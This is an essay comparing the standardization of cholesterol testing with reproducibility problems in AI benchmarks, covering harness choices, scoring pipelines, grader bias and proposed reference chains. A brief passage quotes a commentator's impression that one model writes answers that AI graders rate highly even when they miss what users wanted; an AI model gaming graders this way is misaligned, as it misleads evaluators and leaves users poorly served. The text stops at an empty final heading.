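Total cholesterol is the amount of one kind of molecule. LDL cholesterol is the part of that total carried by one class of particle, so its measured value depends on how the chemist separates that class from the others.

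In beta-quantification, the reference procedure for LDL, a chemist spins serum in an ultracentrifuge until the lightest lipoproteins float to the top, removes them, and measures the cholesterol in what remains. The chemist then adds chemicals that make the LDL precipitate, and measures the HDL cholesterol left in solution. LDL is the first measurement minus the second, so measurements of 170 and 50 mg/dL give an LDL of 120. In this example, a 1% error in the first measurement alone would change the LDL result by 1.4%.

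Network laboratories find this harder than measuring total cholesterol. Six of them took all three tests below in every round they appear in between January 2020 and July 2023.

| Test | Limit on bias | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol by Abell–Kendall | 1% | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| HDL by ultracentrifugation | 1 mg/dL | 37 of 45 (82%) |
| LDL by beta-quantification | 2% | 32 of 45 (71%) |

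The limit for LDL is twice as wide as the one for total cholesterol, yet the same laboratories failed the LDL tests three times as often. The Osaka laboratory passed all eight of its total cholesterol tests by Abell–Kendall and failed four of its eight regular LDL tests. The likely causes of the LDL failures are the separation and the subtraction, since the total cholesterol results make poor cholesterol chemistry an unlikely explanation.

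### Seven direct methods and the Japanese reply

Hospitals can't put every sample through an ultracentrifuge, and Friedewald's formula fails when triglycerides are above 400 mg/dL or the patient has recently eaten. In the 1990s manufacturers began selling direct methods, which measure HDL or LDL in whole serum. Their reagents are designed to react with the cholesterol in only one class of particle, so the classes don't have to be physically separated. If a patient's particles are unusual, the reagent may react with cholesterol from other classes or miss some from the intended class.

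Direct LDL tests spread in Japan after a 2007 guideline switched the basis for diagnosis from total cholesterol to LDL. In 2008 a national health check program made LDL a mandatory test.

In 2010 Miller and colleagues compared seven direct methods with ultracentrifugation reference procedures, using fresh samples from people with and without disease. According to Miida's summary of the LDL findings, most of the reagents performed remarkably poorly, especially on samples from people with disease. The result caused much confusion in Japanese clinics, and the 2012 guideline told doctors to use Friedewald's formula.

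Miida objected that some samples came from patients with very rare lipid disorders, whose lipoproteins differ greatly from normal. Working with three medical societies and the reagent manufacturers' association, Miida's group tested 12 companies' LDL reagents on fresh serum from healthy people and from patients with common diseases. Most reagents agreed well with beta-quantification in the healthy group, but some gave results that were too high.

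Manufacturers of the poorer reagents then stopped selling them, improved them or changed their calibrator values. Only four companies kept selling their own LDL methods, and the others switched to reagents from those four. Another study, published in 2017, found the remaining direct methods accurate for both LDL and HDL, including in samples taken after meals. That year's guideline accepted direct LDL tests again.

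The two sides disagreed partly about which patients a test has to work for. A hospital that treats rare lipid disorders needs to know about the failures that Miller and colleagues found, while a program that screens healthy adults has less reason to worry. Some reagents that did badly in Miida's first study had left the market or changed before the last one, which partly explains the good results of 2017. The Japanese studies therefore don't show that the 2010 study was wrong about the reagents then on sale. Miida led the studies and the manufacturers' association took part, but the withdrawals are persuasive because companies acted against their own commercial interest.

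The episode also shows that changing a calibrator's value can't correct a reagent that gives high results for one patient and low results for another. Direct methods make this kind of error with unusual particles.

Direct LDL results still vary widely between laboratories. Ćwiklińska and Fijałkowska (2025), in *Harmonisation of Low-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol Results Obtained with Different Direct Methods*, analyzed an international survey that sent laboratories fresh, unprocessed serum from single donors between January 2020 and October 2025. The median CV between laboratories was 8.7%. At that CV, about 95% of laboratories would report between 108 and 152 mg/dL for a specimen with an LDL of 130 mg/dL. Among laboratories using Roche's method, the median CV was only 3.3%, so differences between methods cause much of the variation.

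Direct LDL tests in the 2020s agree less well than total cholesterol tests did 30 years earlier, when the 1993 study of fresh-frozen serum found a CV of 4.6% between laboratories. Ćwiklińska and Fijałkowska compared each method with the laboratories' consensus, not with beta-quantification, so their figures don't show which methods are accurate.

### A portable meter in 2026

Small devices can still have trouble measuring total cholesterol. Guzmán-Aquino, Rivera-Sánchez and colleagues tested 11 Mission meters on blood from 120 people in Mexico City (*Analytical Agreement and Diagnostic Performance of a Commercial Point-of-Care Lipid Testing System*, 2026). The meters read total cholesterol 8.3% higher on average than a hospital analyzer (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 10.1%).

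The error grew with the cholesterol level. The line that Guzmán-Aquino and colleagues fitted to the results was

Meter result = 1.301 × analyzer result − 33.6

| Analyzer | Meter, from the fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 150 mg/dL | 162 mg/dL | +8% |
| 200 mg/dL | 227 mg/dL | +13% |
| 240 mg/dL | 279 mg/dL | +16% |

The average understates the error at the cut-offs because the participants' mean cholesterol was only 180 mg/dL. The CDC's certification test avoids this by calculating the bias separately at 200 and 240 mg/dL.

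Guzmán-Aquino and colleagues nevertheless describe the meter's diagnostic performance as excellent. It found 39 of the 40 people with high total cholesterol (200 mg/dL or more), but a meter that reads too high will rarely miss a high value. This meter also flagged 21 of the 80 people below 200, so about a third of its positive results were wrong. That may be acceptable for screening if a laboratory repeats every positive test, but repeat tests are hardest to get in places with few laboratories, where the researchers especially recommend the meter.

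The network had certified a Mission meter from its manufacturer, ACON Laboratories, in January 2023. According to CDC, the certificate for whole blood, which the Mexico City study used, would have expired two years later. The Mexican result doesn't prove that the certification was wrong. The strips probably came from other lots, and the study's reference was a routine analyzer with its own unknown bias. For the meter to be within 3.3% of the CDC's scale, however, that analyzer would have had to read almost 5% low on average, and about 11% low at 240. Two earlier studies cited by Guzmán-Aquino and colleagues also found that Mission meters read high, by 19% in one and by 3.5 to 11.1% in the other. The meter is therefore the more likely source of most of the error.

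### What standardization was worth

In 2008 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ended 50 years of funding for the CDC's lipid standardization work to save money. A steering committee at the National Association of Chronic Disease Directors asked the association for a study of the program's value, which became *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States* (Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young, 2011).

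They multiplied three numbers:

Benefit = life-years gained × share credited to standardization × value of a life-year

Hoerger and colleagues started from earlier research, which estimated that lower cholesterol and statins had prevented or postponed about 111,600 deaths from heart disease in 2000 and saved 1.35 million years of life. They asked four experts how much of the fall in cholesterol they would credit to the CDC's programs, and the median answer was 5%. The researchers used three figures from economics and regulation for the value of a life-year.

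| Share credited | Benefit if a life-year is worth $50,000 | If it is worth $113,000 | If it is worth $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $338 million | $763 million | $2.0 billion |
| 1% | $676 million | $1.5 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 5% | $3.4 billion | $7.6 billion | $20.3 billion |

The programs cost $1.7 million a year. At the lowest value assigned to a life-year, they would pay for themselves by saving 34 life-years a year, or 0.0025% of the total.

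The result depends almost entirely on the share credited to standardization. The experts put that share at anywhere from 2–3% to more than 50%, and told the researchers that it was difficult to estimate. They may have been answering different questions. The trials that showed doctors whom to treat required comparable measurements, so standardization deserves a large share if the question is what made those trials possible. But if the question is how much higher cholesterol would have been without the CDC's programs, the answer could be very small.

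A funder in 2008 needed to know what would be lost if the programs closed. Hoerger and colleagues thought bias was unlikely to return to its 1980 level. To illustrate the possible loss, they assumed that the programs were responsible for 1% of the gains and that closure would undo a tenth of that. At $50,000 per life-year, the loss would be about $68 million a year, still 40 times the programs' cost.

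The study also left out costs. Omitting fees matters little, since a year's total cholesterol certificates would cost manufacturers and laboratories at most about $290,000 at 2004 prices. Omitting the cost of treatment matters more, because many of the life-years came from statins. If part of the benefit is attributed to the program, part of the treatment cost should be too.

The analysis makes a good case that the program was cheap enough to be worthwhile even if its effect was tiny. It is not evidence that the effect was worth $7.6 billion. It also can't show what the network alone contributed, because it combines the network with the CDC's older program for research laboratories.

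### The program in 2026

A 2024 version of CDC's *List of CRMLN Member Laboratories* lists eight members. The laboratories in the 2023 test results are in Rotterdam, Osaka, Vancouver, La Plata, Beijing, Cheongju, Paris and Cincinnati, so the network, which began with nine American laboratories, had only one American laboratory by then.

The CDC's laboratory runs both methods for total cholesterol. In February 2024 it received accreditation under two international standards for calibration laboratories, according to CDC's *CVD Reference Laboratory*. The accreditation gives the network's lead laboratory an outside check on its competence.

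CDC's *CVD Certified Assays and Participants*, updated in October 2026, reports more than 500 participants in over 30 countries across its standardization programs. It also lists 34 total cholesterol certificates issued to manufacturers and 320 issued to clinical laboratories in "the last 12 months". The laboratory figure is out of date, since the same number appears in CDC's *List of CRMLN Certified Clinical Laboratories* (April 2024).

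Since a laboratory's certificate lasts six months, 320 certificates a year means about 160 are valid at any time. In 1992, about 130 of the 167 US laboratories that applied passed. Direct certification of laboratories has therefore hardly grown in 30 years, even though the newer figure includes laboratories abroad. The network still reaches patients almost entirely through manufacturers.

Certification continued after the federal staff cuts of 2025. The Cincinnati laboratory's certificate runs to January 2026. The CDC's *List of Certified Participants* (2025), which covers the program for clinical and research laboratories, gives results for the third quarter of 2025, and the CDC has since posted lists for the next two quarters. These records don't cover staffing, waiting times or how much testing the CDC can still do.

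## 2023–2026: how AI test scores change with the way a test is run

In November 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in one set-up and 70.3% in another. Faisal (2026) reports both figures in *ARC Prize 2026*. They come from ARC Prize, the foundation that built the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into simple puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline. A score of 100% means the model completed every level at least as efficiently as the baseline.

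To play a game, a model needs software, called a **harness**, that shows it each screen and carries out the action it picks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that the model's developer offers its customers.

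| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's results table, which lists one score per model without the harness used, but it is too high to be the Standard result. Fable leads in one column and Astra in the other, so which model looks best depends on the harness.

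Both columns can be correct. The Standard harness measures how well a model plays from its own notes, and the Provider Adapter measures how well it plays with the memory features available to customers. Similarly, a chemist who measured free and total cholesterol in the same serum would get two different results, both correct.

It is a mistake to compare a score from one column with a score from the other. In September, OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, and many reports compared this with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement.

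No simple correction converts one kind of score into the other. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works through a problem before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
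| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |

More effort raised scores substantially on the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, where TNW reports 96.7% even with reasoning off. Chemists could correct Abell–Kendall results by dividing them by 1.016 because the offset was nearly the same for every serum. The offset between the Standard and adapter scores depends on the effort setting, and it is larger for Gemini than for Fable.

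### The argument over a fair set-up

In July, OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and its conversations were condensed.

ARC Prize replied that it avoided provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, its co-founder François Chollet then accepted general settings that are open to all customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. Zeng and colleagues' harness, for example, has models write each game's rules as a program and test it. They measured scores of 95 to 99% on the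 public games with this harness, without changing the models.

Chollet's rule makes sense for a buyer, who can use the same features. It works less well for comparing the models alone, because developers offer different features. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue".

OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol and the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came from different harnesses and different games, so comparing them could not establish which model was better. Opus 5's score came from games that ARC Prize does not publish, on which Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official harness. If OpenAI's settings had raised that score by the same factor of 2.9, Sol would have reached about 22%, below Opus 5.

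### Prompts, limits and the reading of answers

Other differences are faults. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) used 10 models to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. Where possible, they changed only one part of the procedure and kept the questions and the model the same.

| What changed | Model | Score before | Score after |
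|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on answer length: 5 tokens, then 16 | GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| Extraction: the whole output must match, then only its beginning | Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Scoring: read the written answer, then compare the options' probabilities | Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% |
| Unreadable answers: ignore them, then count them as wrong | Gemma-4 | 100% | 0.2% |

The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16 tokens (words or parts of words), so every request failed. The software then graded the error messages, and a few contained the right letter by accident. Gemma-4 got a perfect score because only two of its 1,000 answers were readable and both were correct.

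Prompt wording caused similar failures. One benchmark's prompt contained a placeholder that showed where the answer should go. Four of the 10 models copied the placeholder, continued the instructions or returned mostly nothing instead of answering. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder. On another benchmark, the researchers compared prompts that asked for an immediate answer, supplied worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The same model's score differed by up to 40 points between these styles, and the median difference was 7 points.

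Letting a model reason at greater length can lower its score. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra edited a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, the small model had repeated itself on 93% of the problems until it reached a cutoff of 32,768 tokens. In an independent rerun with its long "thinking" mode switched off, the default setting, the unedited model scored 44 to 52%. The edit fixed the looping, but the sixfold gain depended on testing the original model in thinking mode, which suited it badly.

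Scores also rise with the number of attempts. Zeng and colleagues ran each game with one model, reran the games that scored below 80 with another, and kept the higher score. A model that solves any given puzzle half the time will score about 50% with one attempt per puzzle, 75% if the tester counts the better of two, and 97% with the best of five. The 97% is useful to someone who can recognize a correct solution among the five, but it is a poor estimate of a user's chance of getting one on the first try.

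These problems also affected earlier models. In 2023 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, compared three versions of the software used to run MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third.

### Typical differences and changed rankings

The usual effect is much smaller than the largest. Among the models that Berriche and colleagues found affected, changing the extraction rule moved the score by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. For the two ways of scoring multiple-choice answers, the median was 2.8 points and the maximum 40.9. Many AI evaluators could therefore run a test slightly differently and get nearly the same score with one model, then see the score drop sharply with the next.

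No method in the 1993 cholesterol study was off by more than 6.3%. The AI audit found much larger errors, but the researchers were looking for failures, and only in cybersecurity, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary AI tests go wrong.

Even so, the faults changed how the models ranked. Berriche and colleagues built a common harness that fixed the prompt format, length limit, extraction rule and six other settings as far as each benchmark allowed. Nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On one 100-question benchmark, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, meaning that models with higher ranks before tended to have lower ranks under the common harness.

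The changes in rank are unlikely to be due to the particular questions used. When the researchers redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws. But the common harness is not a reference method. It relies on one grader model to read the answers, and the researchers call it a diagnostic tool, not a universally correct evaluator. Their results are good evidence that the old rankings were unreliable, but weaker evidence that the new ones are right.

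### When different organizations report the same test

Few public results can be checked against another organization's results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs.

Of the roughly 900 combinations reported by more than one organization, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. But of the 181 sets of results in which several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 (52%) did. The 52% figure is more relevant to reproducing a test because it compares scores on the same metric. It is still uncertain, because organizations may choose to retest models whose scores look doubtful, and the threshold does not account for random variation.

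*Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on a method for training models, lists some of these disagreements. Three companies reported scores of 92.9, 90.4 and 89.5% for Qwen3.5-122B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. The highest and lowest scores differ by about one problem, so chance could explain much of the difference. For GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, NVIDIA reported 58.3% and the benchmark's owner reported 45.3%. This gap is harder to explain by chance. It also can't be explained by a developer favoring its own model, because OpenAI developed GPT-OSS.

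Developers often copy such figures into their own comparisons. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models. In 22 of them, developers took some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports, and in only eight did they rerun every rival model in one set-up. Eight reports included any third-party evaluation. Copying saves money, and developers sometimes cannot run a rival's model, but it can make a difference in set-up look like a difference between models.

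Published scores can also change after release. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run, but the first change to the Fable score was nearly 10 points.

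### Scoring rules and graders

Two AI evaluators can disagree even when they grade the same work. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, that test how well AI agents speed up existing programs. Eight agents appeared on both, and the benchmarks ranked nine of the 28 possible pairs of agents in opposite orders.

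GSO and SWE-fficiency combine results across tasks differently. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent reaches a reference speed, while SWE-fficiency takes a harmonic mean, which gives poor results extra weight. In a hypothetical example, agent A doubles the speed of two programs, while agent B makes one of them 10 times as fast and leaves the other unchanged. A has the higher harmonic mean, 2.0 against 1.8. But if the reference is three times the original speed, B scores higher under GSO's rule because it passes one task and A passes none.

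When the researchers applied a GSO-style rule to the SWE-fficiency results, disagreements fell from nine to six. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results reduced agreement. The scoring rule therefore explains some of the conflict, but the tasks or other parts of the tests must explain the rest.

*Rollout Cards* (2026) lists 37 discrepancies in how software for testing agents reports success, cost and time. Only five come from applying two scoring rules to identical output, which is the clearest evidence that the rule itself changed the number. Another 13 come from comparing separate runs of the same model on the same work, so chance or other settings could also have contributed to the difference.

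A grader also has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Security analysts use both "APT28" and "Fancy Bear" for the same group of hackers. Two of the benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited test whether models can name an attacker. One offers a lenient score that accepts such aliases, and the other uses a strict grader. A single model's scores under the different rules varied by as much as 70 points, although the benchmarks' questions also differ.

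The answer key can also be wrong, and an error in it affects every model's score, much as a wrong label on a calibrator affects every patient's result. Berriche and colleagues flagged questions on which most models disagreed with the key and checked 998 of them with an automated search of outside sources. The key was wrong in 238 cases, and the models were wrong in 653. Correcting the key by majority vote would therefore have added more errors than it removed. Similarly, laboratories with the same equipment could agree because they shared a bias.

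Developers increasingly use AI models as graders, which can introduce its own bias. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that an AI grader will rate highly, even when they aren't what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement. If it is right, several similar graders could agree on a score that is too high, and only a comparison with human experts or a checkable result would reveal the error.

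### Bias, scatter or a different quantity

Someone who wants AI evaluators to agree has to know why their scores differ, because each cause needs a different remedy.

| Kind of difference | Examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Grading error messages; a wrong answer key | Correct the procedure |
| Scatter | Chance in the questions chosen or in the model's answers | Use more questions or more runs |
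| A different quantity | Standard harness or Provider Adapter; one attempt or five | Name the quantity and compare like with like |

Scatter is the easiest to calculate. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, the standard error on a test of 100 questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points

so the 95% margin is about 8 points. On 30,000 questions it is less than half a point. The largest benchmark in the cybersecurity audit had 30,000 questions, yet its software stopped reading Qwen3.6's output at the first line break, before the model had given an answer. Correcting this and allowing enough room for the model's reasoning raised the score by 85.9 points. More questions would have reproduced the same error more precisely, just as further visits to a biased laboratory do not correct a patient's average.

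Scatter can also turn into bias if developers choose which run to publish. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five will average about 3.5 points above the true mean. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford, quoted by TNW, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves.

Bias is harder to identify because doing so requires a reference value. GPT-5.4's score of 0.3% was clearly wrong, since the model never received the questions, but whether a strict or a lenient grader is biased depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Cholesterol chemists had to make a similar decision about whether to count plant sterols, which changed results by a percent or two. In AI testing, such decisions can change a score by 30 points or more.

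### What already serves as a common reference

AI evaluators share some tools. Reuel and colleagues drew on results from three widely used software packages, HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect AI, which let different organizations run a benchmark from the same code. Shared code removes many accidental differences in how a test is run, but users still choose settings such as the prompt and the length limit, and a fault in the code will affect everyone who uses it.

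Another project, Every Eval Ever, provides a common format for recording how someone ran a test. Most public results omit much of this information. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat them. In 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported none. Without those settings, a second evaluator who gets a different score cannot tell whether the first made a mistake or ran a different test.

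MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes reference implementations for its MLPerf benchmarks, which mainly compare how fast computer systems train and run AI models. A system's time counts only if it reaches a set level of quality. The reference implementations are a useful precedent for specifying a test procedure in code, but the benchmarks do not measure how capable or safe a model is.

Independent organizations also rerun tests. The firm Artificial Analysis ran 13 benchmarks with its own harness, and *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) matches those measurements with developers' scores. Such reruns put many models through one procedure and can reveal discrepancies, but the organization's harness may suit some models better than others, as OpenAI said of ARC Prize's harness.

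ARC Prize controls the questions as well as the harness. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it reports top scores only on tasks it has held back, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* also counted unfinished tasks as wrong, so leaving out hard tasks could not raise a model's score.

Even this standard has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. The leaderboard once showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, but GPT-6 Astra's Standard result cost $26,098. Either change may have improved the test, but scores from before and after are not strictly comparable unless someone runs the same models both ways, as network laboratories did with old and new control serum.

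Government AI institutes have begun to test models together. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint exercise that included tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge and in several languages. This resembles a survey in which several laboratories measure the same serum. Comparing the results can show how far the institutes differ, but to tell which is right, they must first agree on what to measure and on a reference result.

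## What a chain of reference evaluators would need, and where the comparison fails

The idea of treating an AI test as a measuring instrument goes back at least to *Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019). Scientists don't report a length without knowing how precise their instrument is and how small a difference it can detect. The paper argued that AI researchers often compare two systems on a dataset without checking whether the dataset can detect the difference between them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still listed metrology, the science of measurement, as an open research area, because methods of assessing AI risk generally lacked standardization, repeatability and precision. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) matches the parts of a measurement chain to the parts of a medical AI system, and defines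 traceability as being able to follow a result back to a documented source. This scheme is conceptual and still needs testing.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) uses the CDC's lipid program as a direct precedent for a plan in which an AI model judges the advice that other AI models give to professionals such as doctors and lenders. The judge scores whether the advice follows the relevant policy and whether evidence supports it. An institution would first check the judge against human experts, have it score the same sample twice to see whether the results repeat, and test it for known faults such as favoring long answers. The institution would rerun these checks periodically.

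In a small trial, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists each wrote a treatment plan for each of 19 fictional rheumatology patients, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the 57 plans. When Gemini scored them again, it gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81% of the time. These figures measure scatter, so a judge with a large bias could do equally well. The specialists averaged 1.95 out of 3 for evidence, below GPT-4's 2.11. Tempest-Walters explains that Gemini checked each plan against one guideline, while the specialists gave terse reasons and used some therapies whose evidence lay outside it. The evidence score therefore measured agreement with that guideline rather than the quality of the treatment.

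Tempest-Walters also gets the history of cholesterol testing out of order, writing that manufacturers had to improve poor reagents before certification, and that only then could the Framingham researchers link cholesterol to heart disease. They published that link in 1961, and the CDC didn't set up its network until 1989. The order matters because Tempest-Walters leaves the comparison with real outcomes to the last stage of the plan. Chemists had evidence about outcomes early, which gave them a reason to keep one cholesterol scale rather than another.

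### Five levels

An AI counterpart of the CDC's chain might look like the one below. Parts of it exist, but the chain as a whole is an inference from the cholesterol case.

| Cholesterol | AI counterpart | Existing parts |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive method at NIST | A panel of experts who grade a sample of outputs slowly, under written rules | Human audits of AI graders |
| CDC reference method | A frozen reference implementation, including its grader | Shared test software |
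| Network laboratories | A few organizations that have shown they can reproduce the reference | Joint tests by government institutes |
| Certified commercial systems | Certified graders and test software | Published pass rules for graders |
| Hospital results | Scores from developers and other AI evaluators, with a record of the settings | A common record format |

Expert judgement belongs at the top of the chain because most automated graders are meant to imitate it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from ten governments' AI bodies, recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

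But experts are a much weaker standard than a mass spectrometer. Tempest-Walters cites a 2023 study in which people agreed with one another on 81% of comparisons between two answers. A panel reduces this scatter. If three experts each judge 90% of outputs correctly and err independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. But a panel can't remove an error that all its members share. Where a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language, that check would make a better top level than any panel.

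*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) argues for dropping human judgements because people can no longer tell the best outputs apart. It proposes trusting a test when unrelated families of AI judges agree on how models rank, the finding repeats with other judges, and the test ranks older and newer models in their known order. These checks would catch an erratic grader but miss a bias that all the judges share. They would also miss a constant error, since a grader that scored every model 10 points too high would still rank them correctly.

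Shared errors seem to be common. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, two AI judges agreed with a human majority on 90.8% and 91.5% of the responses that people had also graded. If the judges' errors had been independent, they would have agreed with each other on at most about 84% of responses. They agreed on 96.3% across the full test. Either the judges shared most of their errors or the human majority was often wrong, and more agreement between judges would not show which. Similarly, agreement among Kodak's laboratories could not show that all of them read about 5% low.

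### Copying the reference

A reference implementation would specify everything that can change a score: the questions, the prompt, the tools, the length limit, the number of attempts, the rule for reading answers, the grader and the scoring code. Much of this is easier to copy than the Abell–Kendall method, because running software doesn't require trained laboratory staff. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) checked its scoring code against established libraries, and scores from fixed formulas matched to within 0.00001. Scores from an AI grader varied from run to run, with a standard deviation below 0.05.

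The grader is also the part most likely to disappear. *AgentStripes* (2026) points out that a company can change or retire a model while keeping its name, after which nobody may be able to reproduce its behavior. The keeper of the reference would therefore need a grader it could store, which means having the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The keeper could also store an ordinary open model and include it in every batch of tests, much as network laboratories ran control serum. If the open model's score changed by more than chance would explain, something in the procedure had changed.

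Even if anyone can copy the software, a network's members would add capacity, and they could test unreleased models or use questions too sensitive to publish. They would also have to prove that their copies worked, since a wrong length limit alone reduced GPT-5.4's score to almost nothing.

The governments' AI institutes are the nearest thing to such a network. In an early pilot, their group, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, ran one model on two test platforms and recorded settings so that members could compare methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later exercise on AI agents. In one part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, the institutes measured how often AI judges disagreed with human annotators. The institutes were mainly studying methods, not trying to show that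 each could get the same result.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what all ten members did in the three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no published record of it running a model. The CDC, by contrast, made every laboratory in its network measure blind samples every month.

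Adan and colleagues also raise a difficulty for the whole scheme by arguing that an independent AI evaluator needs control over what it tests and how, as well as enough computing power and access to the model. A network laboratory gives up control over the method, because its copy of the reference method is useful only if it follows the original. Members of the CDC network accepted this loss of control for one chemical test. AI institutes might accept it for a few shared tests if they had a say in choosing them and stayed free to run others.

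### Certificates for graders

The CDC reached most hospitals through a few dozen manufacturers. Widely used test software offers similar reach in AI evaluation. According to *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), which describes a leaderboard for Portuguese, EleutherAI's test software became a common choice partly because Hugging Face had built its own leaderboard on it. A certificate for such software would have to name the exact settings, as the CDC's certificates name the instrument, reagent and calibrator.

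Researchers have already written rules that resemble a certification test for graders. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first requires a grader's scores to have a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. A grader thateets this requirement counts as human-like if its chance-adjusted agreement with people is within one standard deviation of the average agreement among people. As in the CDC's protocol, the correlation can't reveal a constant bias. The second step would catch a large bias, but it doesn't set a specific limit on bias.

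*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) checks a grader's consistency before comparing its judgments with people's. This order is sensible because testers can find an erratic grader without paying experts.

Certification would need fresh outputs from current models, because a developer could tune its grader to old outputs that had become public, and newer models may make mistakes that the old ones never made. The grader and the reference could score identical text, which is a closer match than two portions of a blood specimen. Testing the software that runs a model is harder, because the reference and the new software would each generate their own outputs, and some of the difference between them would be due to chance.

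A certificate should lapse when any component of the grader changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats four successive versions of one company's model, MiniMax-M2 to M2.7, as separate judges to audit. Having each version grade the same outputs would show whether an update had shifted the scores. The certificate might also need to lapse when a new kind of model appears, even if the grader stays the same.

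The last link is the record of how someone produced a score. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared collection that already covers 22,235 models. But Reuel and colleagues found that only 104 of 5,079 results for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, included the basic settings needed to repeat them. Even complete records would not be enough, because a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose, as NIST stresses in its policy on traceability.

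### How many outputs a comparison needs

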